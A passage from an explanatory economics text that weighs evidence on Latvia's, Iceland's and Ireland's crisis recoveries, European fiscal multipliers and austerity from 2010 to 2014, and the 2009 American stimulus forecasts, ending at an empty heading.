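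David Romer, an economist at Berkeley, objected that prices had not fallen relative to those abroad, so the export boom might have had nothing to do with labour costs. Blanchard and colleagues admit that they lack the evidence from individual firms to settle the point. Their case against Darvas on productivity is stronger. Darvas's data ended in 2011, when firms had only just stopped cutting jobs. Two years later, productivity was still rising in manufacturing industries that had started hiring again, so layoffs can't account for all of the gains.

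### The dispute over Latvia

Latvia's government kept the currency peg and made early, deep spending cuts, and both sides in the argument over austerity have cited the result as evidence. In a 2011 book, the Swedish economist Anders Åslund and Valdis Dombrovskis, the prime minister who had carried out the cuts, treated the policy as a success. They argued that the cuts convinced investors that Latvia could pay its debts and hold its peg. Growth returned at the end of 2009, and Latvia repaid the IMF in full in late 2012, several years early, as Moore (2013) notes in *Latvia's Economic Potential*.

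Paul Krugman described the same record as a "Depression-level slump" with a partial recovery, in which unemployment had fallen partly because so many people had left. In December 2008 he had called Latvia the new Argentina. Argentina's currency peg had collapsed in 2002, but Latvia's held, so the comparison failed as a prediction. Darvas still thought that devaluing would have made Latvia's slump shallower. He reasoned that Iceland had suffered less despite larger foreign debts and a much bigger shock.

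Blanchard and colleagues challenged both sides, though they had an interest in the answer, since Blanchard was the IMF's chief economist during the programme and Griffiths had led the IMF's mission to Latvia. They first showed that austerity did not cause most of the slump. Output fell by 25% between the end of 2007 and the autumn of 2009, but cuts and tax rises worth only about 2% to 3% of GDP took effect in the first half of 2009. A collapse in lending and exports caused much of the fall, and they attribute much of the rest to fear. By January 2009 sales of new cars had fallen to 18% of their 2007 level.

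The timing also does not support the claim that the cuts caused the recovery. Interest rates on three-month loans between banks fell from 21% in June 2009 to 3% the next February, but the fall matched a decline in fear of devaluation, and rates for private borrowers showed little relation to the government's credit risk. Spending would probably have revived anyway as people became less afraid.

They also argued that by the middle of 2013 the recovery was largely complete, even though output was still 11% below its peak and unemployment was 11.4%. They considered 2007 the wrong standard because the economy had been so overheated. Inflation had passed 10%, and the price of flats in Riga, the capital, had quadrupled in three years. The European Commission estimated at the time that output in 2007 was 3% above its sustainable level, and by 2013 it had raised the estimate to 12%.

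Krugman doubted that any economy could run so far above its capacity. He searched IMF data on all advanced countries since 1980 and found only four other cases of output more than 10% above capacity, including Greece in 2007. He thought the Greek figure was silly and blamed the IMF's method, which estimated capacity partly by averaging output over time. A later collapse therefore lowered the estimate for earlier years and made the boom look like overheating. He acknowledged that Blanchard and colleagues had relied on inflation and unemployment instead.

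They had estimated that Latvian inflation holds steady when unemployment is 13.3%. This is a startling figure for a country with weak unions and a low minimum wage, and they said they could not explain it. It is now possible to test it. Unemployment fell to 6.3% in 2019, seven points below the estimate. Their equation adds about 0.55 points to inflation, relative to what people expect, for every point that unemployment is below 13.3%:

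0.55 × (13.3 − 6.3) ≈ 3.9 points

Inflation should therefore have been about four points higher than expected, but it was under 3%. The sustainable rate of unemployment may have dropped after 2013, as Latvia's workforce shrank. If it did not, the estimate of that rate was too high, and Latvia had much further to recover in 2013 than Blanchard and colleagues thought. The later record favours Krugman on this point.

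Krugman's best argument, however, was that if Blanchard and colleagues were right, Latvia's experience held no lessons for Spain or Italy. If Latvia had been wildly overheated, even a Keynesian would have recommended spending cuts. And if its productivity was growing fast because it was catching up with richer countries, firms could cut costs without the wage cuts that usually make internal devaluation so painful. Blanchard and colleagues had come close to saying the same, since they noted that similar policies in southern Europe were accompanied by shrinking output and, at first, falling productivity.

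### Choosing the dates and the measure

Forbes put two graphs of the same five countries side by side. In Krugman's, each country's output is 100 at its pre-crisis peak, and Latvia performs worst. In the other, by Benn Steil and Dinah Walker of the Council on Foreign Relations, output is 100 at its lowest point, and Latvia ranks second. Both graphs are correct. Latvia's output in mid-2013 was 11% below its level at the end of 2007, 18% above its level in the autumn of 2009, and about two thirds above its level in early 2000.

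A country's recovery looks stronger when measured from the bottom if its economy fell a long way, and weaker when measured from the peak if it had a bubble. Starting in 2000 avoids both problems, but it mixes the results of crisis policy with years of unrelated catch-up growth.

Latvia's output per head recovered faster than its total output because its population shrank by 7.7% between early 2008 and 2013. By then, Eurostat's estimate of output per head, adjusted for price differences between countries, was already 9% above its 2008 peak. Blanchard and colleagues calculated that unemployment would have been three to six percentage points higher if emigration had stayed at its normal rate.

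The ranking of Iceland and Ireland depends on the end date. Benediktsdóttir and colleagues added up the gaps between each country's actual GDP and a path growing by 1.62% a year, and expressed the total as a share of one year's GDP before the crisis.

| Output lost | After 3 years | After 6 years | After 9 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iceland | 29% | 67% | 86% |
| Ireland | 33% | 79% | 42% |
| Average of 22 banking crises | 18% | 44% | 66% |

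After six years, Iceland looks better than Ireland. After nine, Ireland appears to have lost half as much as Iceland. Ireland's total loss fell because its GDP grew by 26% in 2015, which lifted its output above the path.

The increase of a quarter in Ireland's GDP that year overstated how much richer its residents became. Multinational companies book profits and hold patents and other intellectual property in Ireland, and the income counts towards Irish GDP even though most of it belongs to foreign shareholders. Ireland's output per head officially regained its peak in the same year, so that recovery date means little.

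The CSO now publishes a modified national income that removes the profits of foreign-owned companies and of firms that moved only their headquarters to Ireland, along with the wear and tear on imported intellectual property and leased aircraft. In 2025 it was 55.4% of GDP, according to the CSO's *GNI and De-Globalised Results*. In 2023 Irish GDP shrank by 3.3% while modified income grew by 6.1%.

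Ireland's recovery was real, but GDP greatly exaggerates it. The Irish Times' *Domestic economy grew by almost 5% last year* (2026) reported the first estimate of GDP growth in 2025 as 12.3%, which the Central Statistics Office later cut to 8.0%. Modified income grew by 4.7%, and by that measure Ireland still did better than Iceland or Latvia that year. The Irish Examiner's *Ireland's GDP rises by 12% despite year of economic shocks* (2026) also reported a record 2.83 million people in work.

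The size of Iceland's loss also depends on the path chosen for comparison. If its economy had kept growing at the estimated pre-crisis trend of about 5% a year, Iceland would have had by far the highest output per head in the world by 2017. Benediktsdóttir and colleagues sensibly rejected that trend as a product of the bubble. Iceland's output shrank by 1.3% in 2024, and in the second quarter of 2026 it was 1.1% lower than a year earlier, according to Statistics Iceland's *National Accounts* (2026). These falls came too long after 2008 to be sensibly attributed to the decisions made then.

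### What separates the three countries besides policy

Each country's circumstances largely determined its policies, whereas an experimenter would have assigned them at random. Iceland let its foreign creditors take losses because its banks were too big to save. Ireland had no currency of its own to devalue. Latvia could leave most bank losses to the foreigners who already owned its banks, though Forbes wondered whether those owners would have been as generous after a devaluation.

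The euro constrained Ireland but also helped it. In June 2011 Irish banks owed the euro area's central banks about €100 billion at around 1% interest, a far lower rate than they could have got in the markets.

Each country's exports mattered too. Iceland had fish and aluminium, and then tourism, which by 2016 brought in about 40% of its export earnings, including airline tickets. The cheap króna helped attract tourists, as did an advertising campaign and perhaps the 2010 eruption of the volcano Eyjafjallajökull, which sent internet searches for Iceland to a record high. Ireland's manufacturers were already competitive before the crisis, because most of the rise in Irish labour costs had been in other parts of the economy.

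Small size helps an exporter. Latvia's share of its export markets rose from 0.07% to 0.08%, a gain of one seventh that its competitors would hardly have noticed. Italy could not have increased its share by a seventh so easily. The three countries also differed in emigration, though less clearly. Darvas found that Iceland had the highest net emigration of the three in 2008 and 2009, so emigration cannot explain why it lost fewer jobs, but he cautioned that the figures may be unreliable.

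Dominguez (2017), discussing the Icelandic study at the Brookings Institution, noted that it had no benchmark, such as data from a well-functioning banking system, to help identify which parts of the story mattered. Adding Ireland and Latvia doesn't solve this, because Iceland devalued, let its banks default on foreign creditors and imposed capital controls, while the other two did none of these. If the three policies together saved 10% of output, the devaluation might have saved all of it, or it might have saved 15% while the capital controls reduced output by 5%. Both accounts fit the three countries exactly, and more data on their output couldn't show which is right.

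Three countries are still enough to disprove a claim that something always happens. Iceland sold government bonds to international investors in June 2011, less than three years after its banks defaulted on their foreign debts and while its capital controls were still in force. Investors therefore don't always shut out a country that lets its banks default. Latvia kept its currency peg through a 25% fall in output, so a deep slump doesn't always break a peg. But estimating the size of a policy's effect requires many countries that applied it to different degrees. Nearly every European government cut spending after 2010, some far more than others, but few countries have repeated Iceland's combination of policies.

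## Spending cuts and growth in Europe, 2010 to 2014

When European governments began to cut their deficits in 2010, economists disagreed about whether this would shrink their economies. The standard Keynesian view was that it would, because when a government spends €1 billion less on goods and wages, its suppliers and employees lose that income and then spend less too. The central bank normally offsets part of this loss by cutting interest rates, which also tends to weaken the currency and help exporters. A euro country in 2010 could not count on either effect, because it shared its interest rate and currency with the other members, and the European Central Bank (ECB) had already cut its main rate to 1%.

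Alberto Alesina and Silvia Ardagna had just published evidence for the opposite view, known as expansionary austerity. They looked at large deficit reductions in 21 rich countries between 1970 and 2007, and found that growth often picked up when governments had cut spending rather than raised taxes. They attributed this to confidence, arguing that people who see a government getting its debt under control expect lower taxes and interest rates later, so they spend and invest more now.

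For spending cuts to increase growth, the confidence effect has to be large. If the government buys 20% of a country's output and everyone else buys 80%, then after a cut worth 1% of output, private spending must rise by 1.25% just to keep output unchanged.

Alesina presented the argument to the EU's finance ministers in Madrid in April 2010, according to *Learning about fiscal multipliers during the European sovereign debt crisis* (Górnicka, Kamps and colleagues, 2018). The same year Jean-Claude Trichet, then president of the ECB, told the newspaper Libération that it was "an error to think that fiscal austerity is a threat to growth".

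The weak point of the evidence was how Alesina and Ardagna identified deficit reductions. They looked for years in which the budget balance improved sharply after allowing for the business cycle. But a stock market boom, which usually comes with fast growth, also improves the balance by raising tax revenue, so it can look like a deficit cut that made the economy grow. IMF economists looked instead for spending cuts and tax rises that governments made to reduce deficits. In 15 rich countries from 1979 to 2009, they found that measures worth 1% of GDP lowered output by about 0.5% within two years.

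### The first Greek programme

The forecasts for Greece's first rescue loan also used a multiplier of 0.5. The IMF's *Greece* (2013), a staff evaluation of that programme, compares the May 2010 forecasts with what happened.

| | Projected in May 2010 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Output, 2009 to 2012 | −5.5% | −17% |
| Unemployment in 2012 | 15% | 25% |
| Tightening of the budget, 2009 to 2011 | 10.3% of GDP | 12.7% of GDP |

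The last row is the change in the budget balance before interest payments, adjusted for the recession. Later versions of the programme assumed a multiplier of about 1, which makes it possible to estimate how much of the miss came from this one number:

effect on output as planned ≈ 10.3 × 0.5 ≈ 5 points

effect with the higher multiplier and the actual tightening ≈ 12.7 × 1 ≈ 13 points

The difference of about 7.5 points is roughly two thirds of the 11.5-point miss. This comparison is rough because it leaves out the 2012 cuts. Still, it suggests that the multiplier was the biggest error but not the only one.

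IMF staff give several reasons why Greece's economy did worse than its programme assumed. The programme expected labour and product market reforms to bring private investment, but the reforms stalled. European politicians talked publicly about Greece leaving the euro, and the banks lost 30% of their deposits. The programme also assumed a quick recovery from 2012, with little explanation of what would drive it. Greece had lost 20% to 30% of its competitiveness, and the projections implied that it would regain only about 3% by 2013.

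Private forecasters did no better. Their average forecast in May 2010 was that output would fall by 1.6% in 2011, compared with 2.6% in the programme's forecast.

The evaluation concludes that a deep recession was unavoidable. Greece's deficit before interest was over 10% of GDP in 2009 and nobody would lend to it. A default would have forced it to close that gap within months, and a slower adjustment would have needed more than the €110 billion that the lenders had put up. The staff were judging their own institution's programme, but this part of their reasoning is hard to fault. The sensible comparison for Greece is therefore with slower cuts and a larger loan, or with an earlier write-off of its debts, rather than with no cuts.

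### Testing the forecasters' multiplier

One country can't show whether forecasters in general had the wrong multiplier. Blanchard and Leigh (2013), in *Growth Forecast Errors and Fiscal Multipliers*, tested this on 26 European countries. Both worked at the IMF, and the forecasts they tested were the IMF's own, from April 2010. They estimated this equation:

growth forecast error = *a* + *b* × planned cuts

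The forecast error is actual growth over 2010 and 2011 minus forecast growth. Planned cuts, which include tax rises, are the forecast improvement in the budget balance over the same two years, as a share of GDP, after removing the effects of the business cycle and one-off items.

If the forecasters' model was right, *b* should be zero. They already knew about the planned cuts and had allowed for them, so the size of a country's cuts should give no clue about whether its growth would beat the forecast or fall short. Suppose instead that they assumed a multiplier of 0.5 and the true one was 1.5:

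| Planned cuts | Forecasters' allowance | True effect on output | Forecast error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2% of GDP | −1 point | −3 points | −2 points |
| 4% of GDP | −2 points | −6 points | −4 points |

For each extra 1% of GDP in cuts, growth falls short of the forecast by one more percentage point, so *b*, the assumed multiplier minus the true one, is −1.

Blanchard and Leigh found a slope of −1.095, meaning that growth was about 1.1 points lower than forecast for each additional 1% of GDP in planned cuts. Planned cuts alone accounted for half of the variation in the forecast errors. Investment and household consumption both fell short of the forecasts in countries that planned large cuts, and unemployment was about 0.6 points higher than forecast for every 1% of GDP in planned cuts. The same test on forecasts from 1997 to 2008 gave a slope close to zero, so the method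 does not always show a link between planned cuts and forecast errors.

The slope shows how much the forecasters underestimated the multiplier, so the true multiplier also depends on the one they had assumed. The IMF's forecasters did not write down a multiplier, but Blanchard and Leigh guessed that it averaged about 0.5, which gives a true multiplier of about 1.6. They stress that this is an average across countries and does not show that the cuts were a mistake, because a government also has to consider its debt.

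### Greece, bond yields and the later years

The OECD, a research organisation for mostly rich countries, objected that the result depended on including Greece. Greece planned one of the two largest budget changes in the sample and had a deep recession, so it alone could have tilted the line. Blanchard and Leigh reran the test without Greece and Germany, the two extremes, and the slope shrank to −0.78. Without the five countries that had IMF programmes, it was −0.81. The result is weaker without Greece but does not depend on including it.

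The OECD also thought the euro crisis better explained the forecast errors. Forecasters had assumed that the crisis would fade and that interest rates on the debts of governments with weak finances would fall. Rates rose instead, which hurt growth in the same countries that were making the largest cuts. The European Commission similarly reported in 2012 that the link between cuts and forecast errors no longer held once it took account of the later rise in bond yields.

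Blanchard and Leigh found that the slope shrank only to −0.84 when they adjusted for the rise in the cost of insuring government debt against default. But they doubted that this adjustment was right. If cuts reduce a country's output, its government looks less able to repay, and its borrowing costs rise. Adjusting for borrowing costs then removes part of the effect of the cuts. They preferred to adjust for what forecasters could see in early 2010, such as the cost of default insurance then, and this made almost no difference.

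Their reasoning is right if the cuts themselves pushed yields up. But yields can also rise in a panic that has little to do with the cuts, and then leaving yields out makes the cuts look more harmful than they were. The figures aren't enough to separate the two cases, and Górnicka and colleagues call the debate unresolved.

Another objection is that the result weakens over time. The CPB, the Dutch government's economic forecasting bureau, repeated the test with revised growth figures and extended it to 2015. As before, a negative slope means that growth fell short where governments planned larger cuts.

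| Years forecast | Blanchard and Leigh | CPB |
|---|---|---|
| 2009–10 | −0.70 | −0.67 |
| 2010–11 | −1.10 | −1.31 |
| 2011–12 | −0.47 (not significant) | −0.48 (not significant) |
| 2012–13 | −0.36 | −0.50 (weakly significant) |
| 2013–14 | | 0.09 (not significant) |
| 2014–15 | | 0.04 (not significant) |

The revised data made the result for 2010 and 2011 slightly stronger, but there is little sign of an error after 2011. The CPB concluded that multipliers may have been unusually high in the crisis of 2009, but that the evidence for high multipliers in the later debt crisis is less convincing.

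However, a slope of zero means that forecasters were allowing for the cuts correctly, not that the cuts had become harmless. If forecasters had learned from 2010 and raised their multiplier from 0.5 to 1.5, the slope would have gone to zero even though the cuts did as much damage as before.

### What the forecasters had assumed

Górnicka and colleagues found a way to measure the forecasters' multipliers instead of guessing them. When an EU country's deficit exceeds 3% of GDP, the European Commission recommends a path for reducing it. The Commission therefore has two forecasts for the same country, one with no new cuts and one with the recommended cuts. For France in May 2013 the recommended path had a budget balance 1.6% of GDP better than the other in 2015, and output 0.9% lower relative to its potential:

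assumed multiplier = 0.9 ÷ 1.6 ≈ 0.6

Across 48 recommendations to 24 countries, the average was about 0.25 from 2009 to 2011 and about 0.67 from 2012 to 2015. The earlier figures are less certain because the Commission had published less for those years, so Górnicka and colleagues had to reconstruct the path with cuts.

The forecasters did raise their multipliers, then, as Blanchard and Leigh had suspected. But the early figures may say as much about politics as about economics. Cuts that shrink the economy also shrink tax receipts, so a government has to cut more to reach a given deficit. If the budget worsens by half a point for every point of lost output:

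cuts needed = reduction in the deficit ÷ (1 − 0.5 × multiplier)

To reduce the deficit by 1% of GDP, a government needs cuts of 1% if the multiplier is 0, 1.33% if it is 0.5 and 2% if it is 1. Assuming a low multiplier therefore made tight deadlines look feasible. In November 2009 the Commission proposed that Spain tighten its budget by 1.75% of GDP a year, which implied a multiplier of zero. Finance ministers lowered this to 1.5% but kept the deadline, which implied, probably without their intending it, a multiplier of −0.5, meaning that the cuts would raise output.

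A lower assumed multiplier also lowers the estimate of the true one. With the Commission's own forecasts and an assumed multiplier of 0.25, Blanchard and Leigh's method gives a true multiplier of a little over 1. Górnicka and colleagues then replaced the cuts in the regular forecast with the recommended ones, which were much closer to what governments went on to do. The slope shrank almost to zero, at −0.1. When they excluded Greece, Latvia, Lithuania and Denmark as outliers, it returned to −0.65, which gives a true multiplier of about 0.9.

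This last estimate is less solid than the measurement of the assumed multipliers because it depends on leaving out those four countries. Still, the plausible estimates for 2010 and 2011 range from about 0.9 to 1.6, compared with the 0.25 to 0.5 that forecasters had assumed. None of these estimates supports the idea that the cuts raised growth.

Cronin and McQuinn (2021), in *Fiscal policy and growth forecasts in the EU*, applied the test to one-year forecasts for 26 EU countries in the calmer years from 2013 to 2018. They found a slope of about +0.6, so growth tended to be higher relative to forecast where governments planned to tighten more. They infer that forecasters now overestimated the multiplier. If forecasters were still assuming about 0.67, the true figure would be close to zero. That is possible in a recovery, but something else may have raised growth in the countries that were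 tightening. Ireland and Malta explain only part of the slope. Cronin and McQuinn had already left out the two countries' extreme growth in 2015, but they still had the largest positive surprises in the other years, and excluding them altogether lowers the slope to between 0.4 and 0.46. If growth unrelated to tightening can affect the slope in calm years, an unrelated slump could also have affected it in 2010.

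### Purchases below forecast in 29 countries

House and colleagues avoided the question of what forecasters had assumed by making their own forecasts for the 29 countries whose output they compared. They defined austerity as a shortfall in government purchases, which cover public employees' wages as well as goods and services but not pensions or benefits. The forecast for each country starts from its actual purchases per head in 2009 and grows like this:

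forecast growth = 1.8% a year + 0.024 × gap in output per head with western Europe

The second term matters for central and eastern Europe, where poorer countries were catching up. A country with half the western level of output per head has a gap of about 69% on a logarithmic scale, so its forecast growth is 1.8 + 1.7 = 3.5% a year. They forecast output in the same way, then averaged both shortfalls over 2010 to 2014.

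A government can count as austere by this definition without cutting its purchases. If they are 20% of GDP and it freezes them for five years in a country with forecast growth of 1.8%, they average about 5.5% below forecast over that period, or 1.1% of GDP. The starting year also affects which cuts count. Latvia made its deepest cuts in 2009, so they lower its forecast and do not count as austerity afterwards.

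Differences in austerity accounted for about 75% of the variation in output across the 29 countries. The table shows how far output fell below forecast for each 1% of GDP by which government purchases fell below forecast.

| Estimate | Shortfall in output |
|---|---|
| All 29 countries | 2.22% |
| Without Greece | 1.96% |
| Without Greece, Ireland, Italy, Portugal and Spain | 2.05% |
| Allowing for productivity | 1.79% |
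| Allowing for productivity, tax revenue and government debt | 1.77% |

House and colleagues use the last estimate as their benchmark. It is close to Blanchard and Leigh's 1.6, although the two methods have little in common. By this estimate, the country whose government froze its purchases would have output about 2% below forecast. Adding household debt and interest-rate spreads to the equation made little difference.

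Tax rises and benefit cuts explained little of the variation between countries. This fits poorly with later work by Alesina, Carlo Favero and Francesco Giavazzi, who studied governments' multi-year plans since 1978 and found that cutting spending does relatively little harm to an economy, while raising taxes does much more. Blanchard and Leigh had found that forecasters underestimated the harm from both, and slightly more so for spending cuts, though that difference could be due to chance.

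Both sets of results may be right for their own periods. Most of the plans since 1978 came when a central bank could respond by cutting interest rates, which was much harder from 2010 to 2014. This is the problem Lucas pointed out in the 1970s, since a multiplier estimated under one monetary policy may not hold under another.

### Feeding the cuts into a DSGE model

House and colleagues then built a DSGE model of all 29 economies to see whether it could reproduce this pattern. The model includes the actual trade flows between the countries, prices that adjust slowly and a financial sector in which indebted firms pay more to borrow. Half of consumption comes from people who spend their income as they receive it. The euro countries share an interest rate, while countries with floating currencies set their own.

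The simulation used each country's shortfall in government purchases, along with changes in monetary policy that the model's usual interest-rate rule did not explain. In the model, output fell by 1.94% for each 1% of GDP in austerity, compared with 1.77% in the data. Inflation fell by 0.39 percentage points in the model and 0.44 in the data, and net exports rose in both.

The model understated the general fall in output across Europe and fitted growth rates and exchange rates poorly. It produced an expansion for 2008 and 2009 because it included the stimulus of those years but not the collapse in house prices and lending.

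The size of the effect depends on what goes into the model.

| Version of the model | Fall in output per 1% of GDP |
|---|---|
| Full model | 1.94% |
| Government buys as many imports as private buyers do | 1.63% |
| People's enjoyment of consumption does not depend on how much they work | 1.60% |
| Nobody spends all their income as they receive it | 1.38% |

Without the financial sector in the model, investment hardly responds to the cuts. House and colleagues also assumed that buyers do not switch easily between domestic and foreign goods, which makes it hard for a country to export what its government has stopped buying. They set the elasticity of substitution between the two at 0.5, although the estimates they cite range from 0.9 to 1.5. A higher value would have reduced the effect of the cuts on output.

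This does not vindicate DSGE models, because the modellers put the cause of the slump into the model themselves. Nobody knew in 2009 how far each government's spending would fall below its trend, so the model could not have forecast the divergence. The modellers also built it after the event and could choose features that were known to produce large multipliers.

The exercise is still a test of the model. Defenders of these models say they are meant for comparing policies, and a model used for that should give the right results when the actual policy is fed in. This one got output, inflation and trade roughly right at the same time, for countries of very different sizes. A good fit was not guaranteed, because the fit was much worse when House and colleagues fed in other disturbances in place of austerity. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match to countries' output, austerity alone scored 0.67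 and financial shocks 0.22. Changes in taxes and productivity scored below zero, which is worse than assuming that every country kept to its forecast.

The model also shows why a comparison between countries can understate the total damage. Portugal's austerity of about 6% of GDP goes with a fall in output of about 10% when the ECB can lower its rate in response to the cuts, and about 16% when the rate is stuck. The slope across euro countries is the same in both cases, because the stuck rate lowers output in all of them and the slope measures only the differences between countries.

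With the rate stuck, the model puts output in Greece, Ireland, Italy, Portugal and Spain about 18% below trend by 2014, close to the actual 17%. Without austerity anywhere, output would have been about 1% above trend. If the cuts in these five countries had not affected growth, they should have lowered the countries' combined debt by more than 20% of GDP. In the model, the debt rises by 17% because output and tax receipts shrink. The modeled effect differs by country. Greece's own cuts raise its debt ratio by 35 points, while Ireland's lower its ratio by about 8.

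### Whether the slump caused the cuts

All of this assumes that the cuts reduced output and not the other way round. Governments whose economies shrink collect less tax and often spend less as a result, and this alone could produce a steep slope. If every government kept its purchases at 20% of output, and cuts did no harm, a country whose output fell 10% short of forecast for some other reason would buy 2% of GDP less than forecast. Output would then appear to fall by 5% for every 1% of GDP in cuts.

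This happened to some extent in Greece. Partly because of the deep recession, the first set of cuts and tax rises was not going to meet the deficit target, so in 2011 the government adopted further measures worth 10.5% of GDP over four years.

House and colleagues accept that they have not proved causation. They argue that austerity is the most likely cause because the other possible causes they tested explain little, and because inflation fell and net exports rose, as expected when a government buys less. But the same things happen when households cut their spending to pay off debts, which weakens the second argument.

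Blanchard and Leigh's test is less exposed to reverse causation because it uses the cuts that governments had planned by April 2010, before the later surprises. But it requires an estimate of what forecasters had assumed, which House and colleagues' method does not. Since the two methods have different weaknesses and both show that output fell by more than the cuts themselves, reverse causation is unlikely to account for most of the result, though it could account for some of it.

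### Productivity, the euro and debt

Weak productivity growth is a rival explanation for the divergence, and allowing for it lowers the estimated effect of austerity from 2.22% to 1.79%. This adjustment may be too large, because the cuts may have caused part of the change in productivity. When firms lose customers, they usually keep more staff and machines than they need for a while, and statisticians record this as lower productivity.

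Output fell by about as much for a given amount of austerity whether a country's exchange rate was fixed or floating. In theory, euro membership should matter a great deal, because a country with its own currency can lower its interest rate to offset cuts. House and colleagues explain the similarity by bad luck or bad policy, since the floating countries that cut spending most also kept interest rates higher than usual for their conditions. Without that, their model puts the effect in floating countries at 1%, about half the effect in fixed ones. It also suggests that Greece, Ireland, Italy, Portugal and Spain would have had output about 8 points higher by the end of 2014 with their own currencies. That estimate leaves out the effects on their banks and debts of leaving the euro, which could easily have outweighed the gain.

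The best-developed alternative account comes from a 2017 study by Philippe Martin and Thomas Philippon, who modelled 11 euro countries from the start of the currency to 2012. In their account, households in some countries and governments in others borrowed heavily during the boom. When lenders became worried, interest-rate spreads rose, and governments that had entered the crisis with large debts had to cut spending. They agree that the cuts deepened the recession, but treat them as a consequence of earlier borrowing. They estimate that the peripheral euro countries could have kept employment steady if their governments had borrowed less before 2008, and that earlier action by the central bank to hold down spreads would also have helped.

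House and colleagues found only a weak link between a country's public debt in 2009 and its austerity afterwards. The disagreement comes partly from the samples. Lenders forced a handful of euro countries to cut spending, and those countries affect the results more in a sample of 11 than in one of 29, many of which could still borrow cheaply but cut anyway.

The estimate that the five countries would have had no slump without austerity comes from a model that has no lenders who might refuse. Its governments balance their budgets each year with taxes that do not discourage work or investment, and the interest they pay does not depend on their debt. France, which cut moderately and could borrow at low rates throughout, could have spent more, but Greece could have done so only if somebody had lent it the money.

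## The American stimulus of 2009

The United States tried to end the recession with fiscal stimulus a year before European governments turned to spending cuts. In February 2009, President Barack Obama signed the American Recovery and Reinvestment Act, which was worth $787 billion, or about 5% of annual output. Roughly a third went to tax cuts, a third to aid for state governments and people hurt by the recession, and a third to public investment such as roads and the electricity grid.

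On 9 January, before Obama took office, two of his economic advisers, Christina Romer and Jared Bernstein, had published a forecast of the stimulus's effects. Their chart showed unemployment peaking at about 9% in early 2010 without a stimulus. With one, it would peak just below 8% in the middle of 2009 and be under 7.5% by the summer of 2010. They also projected that the package would add about 3.5% to output and 3.5 million jobs by the end of 2010.

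Unemployment reached 10% in October 2009, above even the chart's forecast for no stimulus. *As Romer/Bernstein Report Reaches Its First Birthday* (2010), a leaflet that Republicans in Congress published the next January, presented the chart as proof that the law had failed. A year earlier, however, the Joint Economic Committee of Congress had complained in *Romer and Bernstein Analysis of Stimulus Effects* (2009) that the forecast provided "no useful standard" for measuring results.

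### Two ways to be wrong

A projection of this kind has two parts:

unemployment with the stimulus = baseline − benefit of the stimulus

Only the left-hand side is ever observed.

| Baseline | Effect of the stimulus | Unemployment |
|---|---|---|
| 9% | Lowers it by 1 point | 8% (the projection) |
| 9% | Raises it by 1 point | 10% |
| 10% | None | 10% |
| 11% | Lowers it by 1 point | 10% |
| 12% | Lowers it by 2 points | 10% |

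An unemployment rate of 10% could mean that the stimulus helped, if the rate would have been 11% without it, or that it did harm, if the rate would have been 9%. Comparing the projection with the outcome therefore can't show whether the stimulus worked.

Running the same model again after a stimulus can't show whether the stimulus worked. Taylor (2011) demonstrated this with two simple models in *An Empirical Analysis of the Revival of Fiscal Activism in the 2000s*. In one, output equals 1.5 times the stimulus plus a shock. In the other, output equals the shock alone. Suppose the government enacts a stimulus of 2 and output falls by 1. Economists who use either model will believe that the result supports their view. Those who use the first infer a shock of −4 and conclude that the stimulus prevented a slump four times as deep, while those who use the second infer a shock of −1 and conclude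 that the stimulus did nothing.

The best-known evaluation of the time had this weakness. Alan Blinder and Mark Zandi estimated in 2010 that unemployment would have been 15.7% instead of 9.5% without the government's response to the crisis, and credited the fiscal stimulus with about 1.5 points of the difference. Future of Capitalism's *Lawrence Lindsey on Blinder-Zandi* (2010) reproduces an objection by Lindsey, a former adviser to George W. Bush. He argued that Blinder and Zandi had assumed each dollar worked about as well as in the past and then multiplied by the number of dollars. He compared this to assuming 1,000 angels on the head of a pin, counting ten pins and announcing 10,000 angels.

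Lindsey's objection is sound, and it applies to low estimates too. Before the money went out, John Taylor, John Cogan and two colleagues used the Smets–Wouters model to predict multipliers averaging about 0.5, while Romer and Bernstein had assumed about 1.5. Rerunning the Smets–Wouters model in 2011 would have produced the lower figure again, regardless of the stimulus's actual effect.

### The baseline

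The timing of the rise in unemployment is good evidence that the baseline was too low. Romer (2010) pointed out in a September speech, *Not My Father's Recession*, that unemployment had passed 8% before the Act became law and stood at 9.5% by June 2009. The government had by then spent a little over $100 billion, about an eighth of the total. If the baseline's 9% peak had been right, that spending would have had to raise unemployment by at least half a point in four months, which hardly anyone claimed.

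Other forecasters had made the same mistake. According to Brookings' *Faulty Economic Forecasts or Faulty Policy Evaluation?* (2009), the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) expected in January 2009 that unemployment without a stimulus would average 8.3% that year and 9.0% the next, which was more pessimistic than the private forecasts. The Fed's staff had been more optimistic than the CBO. Their December 2008 forecast, reprinted in Equitable Growth's *Yes, Christina Romer and Jared Bernstein Were Far on the Pessimistic* (2014), had unemployment peaking at 8.2% and probably assumed a much smaller stimulus. A few people objected at once, including Paul Krugman, who wrote on the day the Romer-Bernstein projection came out that its baseline seemed "kind of optimistic".

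Part of the trouble was bad data. Statisticians first estimated that output had shrunk at an annual rate of 3.8% in the last quarter of 2008, and by 2010 they had revised this to 6.8%. The larger part, at least by June 2009, was that firms cut far more jobs than they normally do for a given fall in output. Romer (2009), in *So, Is It Working?*, worked this out from a rule of thumb known as Okun's law, by which unemployment rises about 0.4 points for each 1% that output falls below its trend:

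expected rise = 0.4 × 7.5% ≈ 3 points

actual rise, December 2007 to June 2009 = 4.6 points

If the old relationship between output and unemployment had held, unemployment in June 2009 would have been about 8%, even with output as low as it was. An error in Okun's law raises the unemployment line on the chart, but it is unrelated to how much output a dollar of government spending produces.

Romer was less consistent about how much the Act had done by June. In August 2009 she credited it with much of the improvement that spring. A VAR of output and employment had predicted that output would shrink at an annual rate of 3.3% in the second quarter, but it shrank at a rate of 1%. A year later she described June as too early for the Act to have had much impact. The two claims differ in tone, but their sizes are compatible. A gap of 2.3 points at an annual rate is about 0.6% of output after one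 quarter, which by Okun's law would lower unemployment by roughly 0.2 points. This estimate is also generous, because the VAR's error includes the effects of the Fed's lending and the bank rescues.

The same timing limits the credit due to the Act. The recession officially ended in June 2009, and the American Action Forum's *Another Strike Against Stimulus* (2010) argued that the Fed must have been the main reason it ended, since so little of the stimulus money had been paid out by then. That is a fair point about when output stopped falling, but it doesn't bear on how quickly jobs came back in 2010.

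Romer went too far in taking the early rise in unemployment as clear evidence that the problem lay in the baseline "and not in the effects of the Act". The early rise proves that the baseline was wrong, but it can't rule out a second error in the estimated effect, because most of the money had yet to be spent.

### Lindsey's corrected lines

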